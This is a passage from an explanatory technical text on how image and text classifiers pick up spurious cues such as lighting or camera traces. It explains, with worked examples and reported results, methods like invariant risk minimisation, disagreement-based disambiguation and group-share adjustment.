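Here σ(s) is the probability that the rule assigns to its own answer. If the two shelters supply the same number of photographs, ordinary training brings σ(s) to the average share of 85%, which corresponds to s = 1.73. The rate is then 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.95) = −0.17 for the first shelter and +0.17 for the second. Both rates are zero only when s = 0, which means the rule ignores brightness.

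If both shelters had an aligned share of 85%, both rates would be zero at s = 1.73 and the penalty would have no effect. If the correlation is complete, p is 1 everywhere and the rates shrink towards zero as s grows, so IRM again permits the shortcut. Each source must also contain both species, so five shelters with only cats and five parks with only dogs would not help, however much their lighting varied.

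Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated it, and can then do worse on new sources than ordinary training. They also found IRM extremely fragile to sampling. The penalty responds to chance differences between sources as well as real ones. With 100 photographs per shelter, head shape might by chance predict the class correctly 97% of the time in one shelter and 92% in the other, and the penalty would treat it as unstable too.

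*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) argues that we should often expect the method to do no better than ordinary training. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a solution that uses only unstable features can satisfy the method's constraint and have a lower training loss than the best invariant solution. It also shows that a flexible, nonlinear network can come extremely close to satisfying the objective and still do worse than chance on sufficiently different data.

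More recent experiments on text are more favourable. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, inserted words into book reviews, news articles and film descriptions so that the words predicted the label. In most of the experiments, the inserted words predicted the label correctly 70% of the time in one training source, 90% in the other and never in the test data. They created the correlation in three ways, corresponding to the causal graphs for a collection procedure, a common cause and selection.

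IRM beat ordinary training on the reversed test in all nine combinations of text and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. For book reviews with words inserted according to the label, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. On ordinary data, where the shortcut still held, IRM was less accurate in every case, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. A method that discards a shortcut should lose some accuracy on such data, because the shortcut still helps predict the label.

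Another experiment used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies, though its strength was adjusted by resampling. When the correlation was reversed in the test data, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. Results were weaker for film reviews, where the shortcut was an actor's name, which may carry meaning of its own. A moderate penalty raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times stronger lowered it to 70.4%, although the network then depended less on the name.

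These results do not answer the theoretical objections, because Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and the theory predicts the worst failures in more flexible networks. They also did not compare IRM with group DRO. Their choice to keep class proportions the same in every source is worth the student copying, because IRM needs this when the label causes the input, as an animal's species causes its appearance in a photograph.

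### Disagreement on unlabelled photographs

Now suppose every labelled cat photograph is dark and every labelled dog photograph is bright, but the student also has 400 unlabelled photographs from future users' phones, 100 from each of the four groups. The method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) suits this case. It trains several classifiers that all fit the labels but disagree on the unlabelled photographs, then uses a few new labels to choose between them.

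The brightness rule and the head-shape rule from the beginning are two such classifiers, except that the head-shape rule, which is right 95% of the time, makes a few errors on the labelled photographs. The brightness rule is wrong on all 200 conflicting photographs, so the two rules disagree on the 190 that the head-shape rule gets right. On the 200 aligned photographs, they disagree only on the 10 that the head-shape rule gets wrong. A person who labels one randomly chosen photograph on which the rules disagree has a 95% chance of favouring the head-shape rule. Labelling three and going with the majority raises this to more than 99%.

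Each label here is far more informative than one in the original collection, where another thousand labels would not have distinguished the two rules. The person only has to recognise a cat in a photograph that one classifier labels a dog, and does not need to suspect lighting in advance.

The unlabelled photographs must not have the same correlation between lighting and class, though. If they came from the student's original two sessions, the rules would agree on nearly all of them. The first step may also fail to produce the right classifier. Two classifiers can disagree because one uses brightness and the other the colour of the floor, in which case neither is a good choice.

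Leask and colleagues, of the company Aligned AI, used a similar approach when they re-created the tank legend. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, to tell bright pictures of tanks from dark pictures of forests. It correctly classified all 30 training pictures that their post shows. They then gave it unlabelled pictures with a weaker link between tanks and brightness. In a sample of 30, most of the pictures it classified as "tank" had no tank.

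Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that fit the original labels in a different way. To compare the two, they looked at the unlabelled pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most. They say the two most extreme pictures were enough to show that the first classifier was using brightness and the second was recognising tanks. According to the post, the second classifier also sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly.

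This is the closest published match to the legend, but it is weak evidence for the method. The post shows pictures but gives no accuracy figures and doesn't fully describe the algorithm. When a commenter asked for technical details, the reply pointed to earlier posts and a forthcoming paper. The claim about brightness also rests on looking at the pictures, since the post reports no test of whether darkening a tank changed the answer. Still, the first classifier failed even though CLIP had presumably learned what tanks look like before fine-tuning, so pretraining alone did not prevent the shortcut.

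### Combining shape and texture

Unlabelled photographs can also help without new labels, if someone can build a classifier that has difficulty using the shortcut. Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, train two networks with different restrictions. One receives only the outlines from an edge detector, so it must rely mostly on shape. The other processes the picture only in small patches, so it must rely on texture and colour.

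Both networks first learn from the labelled pictures. Each then labels the unlabelled pictures it is most confident about, and both continue training on the combined results. They repeat this with a growing share of the unlabelled pictures. Finally, an ordinary network trains from scratch on the labels the pair produced.

In one test, Jain and colleagues tinted the labelled pictures a different colour for each of ten classes. In the other, the task was to recognise gender in celebrity photographs, and the labelled ones showed only blond women and non-blond men. The unlabelled and test pictures did not have these correlations.

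| Network | Tinted pictures | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, labelled pictures only | 14.0% | 67.1% |
| Texture, labelled pictures only | 13.1% | 69.4% |
| Shape, labelled pictures only | 56.0% | 80.9% |
| Texture, after training with shape | 55.3% | 91.4% |
| Shape, after training with texture | 57.7% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the pair's labels | 57.9% | 92.0% |

On the tinted pictures, nearly all of the improvement came from the edge detector, which removes most of the tint. Training on the unlabelled pictures then passed that improvement on to the other networks. The unlabelled pictures were little use without the shape network, and an ordinary network trained on its own guesses reached only 17.6%. On the celebrity photographs, each network improved the other, and the final network scored 11 points higher than the shape network alone.

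The choice of edge detector matters when the cats are photographed in the dark. A detector that marks every brightness difference above 20 would mark the edge between points of 40 and 80 in a daylight photograph, but miss the same edge in a tenth of the light, where the values are 4 and 8. The dark cats would then have fewer outlines than the bright dogs, and the shape network could classify the animals by the number of edges instead of by their heads. Dividing each difference by the local brightness, as the colour-invariant layer does, would remove most of this cue.

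## When does the assumption of invariance fail or do harm?

Dividing by local brightness does not make a dark photograph look like a daylight one, because the dark photograph also has more noise relative to its brightness, may show a flash reflected in the animal's eyes, and probably shows a room instead of a park. Lighting does not change the species, but knowing this does not account for these other differences.

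### Noise in brightened photographs

Suppose the camera adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 units to every pixel, whatever the light. The cat photographs again average 20 and the dog photographs 130. To give both an average of 128, we multiply the pixel values in the cat photographs by 6.4 and those in the dog photographs by 0.98. This also scales the noise, to 12.8 units in the cat photographs and about 2 in the dog photographs. The average brightness no longer differs, but a network can still identify the cat photographs by how much neighbouring pixels vary on a blank wall.

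Giving each photograph a random final brightness does not help, because the noise starts at 10% of the brightness for cats and 1.5% for dogs, and multiplication leaves these percentages unchanged.

The remedy is to add noise to the dog photographs. Since the variances of independent noise add, a dog photograph at 128 needs extra noise of √(12.8² − 2²) = 12.6 units to match the cats. This takes one line of code, but someone has to think of the noise first, and they also have to think of the reflections and the sofa.

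### Traces of the camera

Networks do pick up cues this faint. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied encoders, networks that turn a picture into features for other programs to use. They looked for traces of processing, such as JPEG compression and resizing, and of the camera and its settings, such as the model, exposure time and ISO. ISO controls how strongly the camera amplifies light, and photographers raise it in the dark.

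In one experiment, researchers recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 different JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They then varied the share of photographs that received their class's setting instead of a random one. When the settings were independent of class, they could be predicted from the trained network's features at close to chance level. As the share rose, the settings became easier to predict, and with strong correlations the network became less accurate on the original photographs. It also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, although the researchers had not linked either to class.

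The experiment on camera settings used captioned web images that retained their camera metadata, with the captions sorted into 6,238 topics. Pictures of birds and kitchens, for example, tended to have different exposure times. The researchers built three training sets of 6.4 million images, with associations between topic and camera settings of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily misled by pictures that matched in camera type but not in content.

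This complicates the advice to start from a pretrained network. Such a network may supply features for exposure and ISO as well as for heads, and the last layer could use either to separate dark cats from bright dogs. Stojnić and colleagues did not test that case, but they found that networks trained on identically compressed pictures from an image generator still picked up traces of compression and resizing. A generated picture of a bright cat may therefore carry its own camera traces.

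The results on mitigation are more encouraging. Training with blur, colour changes and greyscale together greatly reduced sensitivity to both kinds of trace. Adding a single layer to already trained networks, and training that layer to hide JPEG settings, reduced sensitivity to other traces too. Recognition of ordinary photographs stayed the same or improved slightly.

### Removing one cue among several

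Stojnić and colleagues point out that this contradicts *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* tested this on UrbanCars, the set of car pictures with two spurious cues.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the effect with addition. In a linear model whose cues are independent within each species, a cue that is right with probability p raises or lowers the score by log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose head shape is right 95% of the time, darkness 88% and an indoor background 98%. These cues then change the score by about 3, 2 and 4 respectively. The table shows the total score for a cat whose head looks like a cat's, where a positive score means "cat".

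| Photograph | All cues | Brightness removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cat indoors | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Bright cat indoors | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Dark cat outdoors | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Bright cat outdoors | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Removing brightness makes the classifier wrong about dark cats outdoors, which it used to get right because darkness helped head shape outweigh the misleading background. Still, the lowest score rises from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model removing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy. Removing only the background is enough here, because head shape outweighs brightness. It therefore makes sense to remove the strongest spurious cue first, which may not be the lighting.

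Alavi tested the theory on 8,000 tiny photographs of cats and dogs with four added cues: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the species 95% of the time. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on similar test pictures and 0.0% on the worst group. Randomising all four cues raised the worst-group score to 70.9%, close to the limit of about 73% for classifying from the animals alone at that size.

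As predicted, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where Alavi removed a helpful cue but left a misleading one. Groups with no misleading cues left were predicted to be unaffected, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points, because the network had been using the added cues to correctly classify animals whose shape it could not recognise.

With eight added cues, removing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. A test that counts changed answers also found none of the eight cues in three of five runs, because altering one cue rarely changed the answer when the other seven outweighed it. Measuring the change in score instead found all eight.

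The effect was smaller on bird photographs with a spurious background and a spurious watermark. Removing the background cue raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

The disagreement with Stojnić and colleagues probably comes from the different kinds of cue involved. Compression, resizing and sensor noise all alter fine detail, so a network that becomes less sensitive to fine detail loses several cues at once. A corner patch and a border have little in common, and the same is true of a cat's lighting and the sofa in the picture. Blurring the images might therefore deal with the noise, but the sofa cue would still need a separate correction.

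### Edits that change the animal

Removing more cues requires more edits, and some will damage the animal in the picture, as when a generator prompted for a bright cat produces a dog. Researchers increasingly use a second program, a validator, to reject such pictures. Alavi uses the term "false accept" for a damaged picture that the validator fails to reject.

Let p be the probability that head shape is right, and R the total worth of the spurious cues that remain. In the linear model, every group stays correct as long as the share of false accepts is below

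(p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1), where σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)).

If we remove only the background, brightness remains, with a worth of 2, and the limit is (0.95 − 0.88) / 0.90, or about 8%. If we remove both, the limit is 50%. Removing more cues therefore makes training more tolerant of bad edits. But if every training example fits the remaining cues perfectly, one false accept can make the maximum-margin classifier give head shape no weight.

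On the bird photographs, 5% false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background cue was removed. Alavi had predicted that training would tolerate 10%, then lowered the figure to 3% after accounting for the unequal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds. On the small cat and dog pictures, accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp limit, so the formula is a rough guide for real networks.

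Checking a random sample of the edits is a practical way to estimate how often they are wrong. If 50 edits are all good, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, which is above the 3% limit for the birds. Getting the upper bound below 3% would take about 100 edits with no errors. Scaling a photograph's brightness needs less checking than a generated edit because it cannot turn a cat into a dog, although it can make the cat too dark or too bright to see.

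Generated edits can also fail by changing too little. On the standard Waterbirds photographs, worst-group accuracy was about 94% with exact background replacements, 80.0% with generated ones, and 74.1% with ordinary training. Across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the background from one kind to the other.

Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to develop the theory, draft the proofs and design the experiments. The simulations agree closely with the theory, but other researchers have not yet repeated the work.

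### Invariance on the training photographs only

A network can also be invariant on its training photographs but not on new ones. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested for this in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* by training a simple classifier to predict a picture's source from a network's features.

They first used digits from five sources, each with its own set of colours. Most methods removed information about the source from the features of the training pictures, but not from the features of pictures from a new source. These methods usually misclassified more than 80% of the new pictures. One exception, a penalty on any dependence between features and source, reduced the error to 9% when its strength was right.

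In experiments on tissue slides from five hospitals, the features became less informative about the hospital during training, but also less reliable for finding tumours in slides from new hospitals. Freezing the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet and training only the last layer reduced the error on the test hospital from 28.7% to 7.7%. This does not prove that invariance made the features less reliable, since the frozen network also had the benefit of pretraining, and Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link is unclear.

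### Coat colour, age and gender

"Lighting does not change the species" is a weaker claim than "brightness does not matter". Suppose the student now wants to tell West Highland terriers, which are white, from Scottish terriers, which are usually black. Dimming a whole photograph keeps the contrast between the dog and its surroundings, so a network trained on dimmed copies can still use the coat to tell the breeds apart. A penalty that removes all information about the brightness of the dog's pixels would remove that cue.

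Kim and colleagues faced a related difficulty with photographs of celebrities. They trained a network on women under 30 and men aged 40 or over, tested it on older women and younger men, and then swapped the sets. In one experiment the network had to recognise gender while unlearning age, and in the other the reverse.

| Task | Training faces | Ordinary training | Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
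| Gender, unlearning age | Younger women, older men | 59.9% | 68.0% |
| Gender, unlearning age | Older women, younger men | 57.8% | 64.2% |
| Age, unlearning gender | Younger women, older men | 54.3% | 65.3% |
| Age, unlearning gender | Older women, younger men | 48.9% | 62.2% |

These gains of 6 to 13 points are smaller than the 15 and 21 points that the same method gained on cats and dogs. On test faces without the planted correlation, the gains on faces shrank to between 0.3 and 4.8 points. Kim and colleagues presume this is because age and gender are really connected in faces, so removing information about one also removes some evidence about the other. They did not test this, and the face tasks may just be harder. But the explanation is plausible, because signs of age such as grey hair and baldness differ between men and women.

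### How removing a feature changes the other weights

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature adds no information beyond the core features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove this for linear models with more features than training examples.

A small example adapted from theirs shows how. Suppose the correct score for an animal is

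2 × ears + 2 × muzzle,

and the brightness of its coat happens to equal ears + 2 × muzzle. The coat is therefore redundant for anyone who can measure ears and muzzle. The only training example has ears = 1 and muzzle = 0, so its score is 2 and its coat number is 1. Many sets of weights fit one example, and training chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

- Without the coat, the smallest weights are 2 for ears and 0 for muzzle, with a sum of squares of 4.
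- With the coat, they are 1 for ears, 0 for muzzle and 1 for coat, with a sum of squares of 2.

Now take a new animal with ears = 0 and muzzle = 1. Its correct score and its coat number are both 2. The model without the coat gives it a score of 0, while the model with the coat gives it the correct score. The training set contained no information about muzzles, but the coat supplied some indirectly.

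The coat could just as easily have misled the model. If coat brightness had been ears − 2 × muzzle, the model that uses the coat would have predicted −2 for the new animal, and removing the coat would have helped. Removal can also affect groups unequally. If the coat is related to muzzles in the first, helpful way and to tails in the second, misleading way, removing it will harm predictions for animals with unusual muzzles and improve them for animals with unusual tails. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the spurious feature against the label does not guarantee that removing it will help.

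Their model gives another reason why shortcuts replace one another. If two spurious features both equal 1 in the single training example, the smallest weights that fit are 2/3 for ears and 2/3 for each spurious feature. Deleting one spurious feature raises the weight of the other to 1. In experiments with celebrity photographs, removing hair colour made a network less robust to changes in whether the person wore earrings.

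These results are a weaker objection to removing lighting than to removing coat colour. In the theory, the core features determine the spurious one, as an animal's breed largely determines its coat. In the student's collection, the session determined the light, so the light should provide no further information about muzzles or tails.

Khani and Liang also propose a remedy that uses unlabelled examples. The model with the spurious feature labels them, and a second model without that feature learns from those labels. The second model had about the same average accuracy as the first, but its predictions did not change when the spurious feature changed.

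### Cats at night and dogs by day

Sometimes lighting is real evidence about the animal. In a town where cats roam at night and people walk their dogs by day, a blurred shape in a dark picture from a garden camera is more likely to be a cat than a dog. A classifier that ignores lighting cannot use this evidence.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, keep the spurious feature and adjust for how common each group is where people use the classifier. The classifier first learns to name the group, such as "dark cat", instead of only the species. For use somewhere else, its probability for each group changes according to

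new probability ∝ old probability × (group's share in the new place / group's share in training).

In the collection where 95% of the photographs are aligned, a well-calibrated classifier given a dark photograph with the head hidden assigns 95% to "dark cat" and 5% to "dark dog". The table shows how these probabilities should change with the place.

| Place | Share of dark cats | Share of dark dogs | Probability of "cat" |
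|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 47.5% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Garden camera | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| No link between light and species | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Link reversed | 2.5% | 47.5% | 5% |

The method estimates these shares without needing labels for pictures from the new place. It starts with the training shares, applies the formula to every unlabelled picture, and averages the results to get a better estimate. It repeats this until the estimate settles.

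Sun and colleagues tried this on coloured digits and on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the patient's sex was the spurious feature. They trained with a strong link between feature and label, then tested at 21 strengths, from complete correlation to complete reversal. Ordinary training did worse the further the link moved from its training value. Methods that aimed at invariance performed about the same at every strength. The adjusted classifier matched them when there was no link and did better when there was one in either direction.

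The gains on standard datasets were less consistent. Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.2% on Waterbirds but fell from 88.0% to 85.0% on online comments.

The main assumption is that each group looks the same everywhere and only its share changes. An infrared picture of a cat in a garden does not look like a dim colour photograph of a cat in a shelter, so the garden camera would probably violate this assumption. The method also needs calibrated probabilities and lighting labels for the training pictures, though a short program can supply the labels. Every group must also appear in training, because if the collection has no bright cats, their share is zero and the formula divides by zero.

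### Learning the local meaning of darkness from head shape

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes a method that needs no lighting labels. It starts with a classifier that uses only stable features, here the head, and applies it to unlabelled pictures from the new place. A second classifier then learns from those predictions how lighting relates to species there.

The first classifier makes mistakes, but the method can correct for them. Suppose it is right about 75% of cats and 75% of dogs, and 80% of the dark pictures from the garden camera show cats. It will label 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the dark pictures "cat". If a and b are its accuracies on cats and dogs, the true share is

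(observed share + b − 1) / (a + b − 1) = (0.65 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 80%.

The method estimates a and b from the first classifier's own confidence, so that confidence has to be well calibrated.

The method classifies a picture by combining the two kinds of evidence. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, a cat-like head gives odds of 3 to 1 in favor of "cat", and darkness gives odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying them gives 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%.

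In a test with coloured digits, the colours were mostly reversed from training. Ordinary training scored 27.9%, invariant risk minimisation 69.7% and this method 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled test data. Gains were much smaller on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Adapting to the sketches raised accuracy on them from 69.7% to 71.8%.

The correction assumes that the evidence from the head means the same thing everywhere and that, within a species, errors about the head do not depend on the light. The second assumption is doubtful for cats in the dark, whose heads are harder to see. If the classifier recognises only 60% of cats in the dark instead of 75%, the calculation above would give 56% instead of 80%. The paper reports one artificial test in which the method scored 88.6%, close to the best possible 90%, even though the corresponding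 assumption was false. It leaves open how far the assumption can be relaxed.

Unlike Sun's method, this one could help even if the training collection has no bright cats, provided the student can get the first classifier another way, perhaps by training on relit photographs. In theory, any classifier better than chance works if there are enough unlabelled pictures. A weak classifier needs many more, because the correction divides by a + b − 1. This doubles any sampling error in the observed share at 75% accuracy and multiplies it by ten at 55%.

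Both methods aim for the most accurate answers overall in the new place, which is different from treating every group equally well. For example, the garden camera will label a dog "cat" if the dog gets out at night and hides its head. If the camera is meant to find lost dogs, ignoring the lighting may be better, even though it is good evidence.
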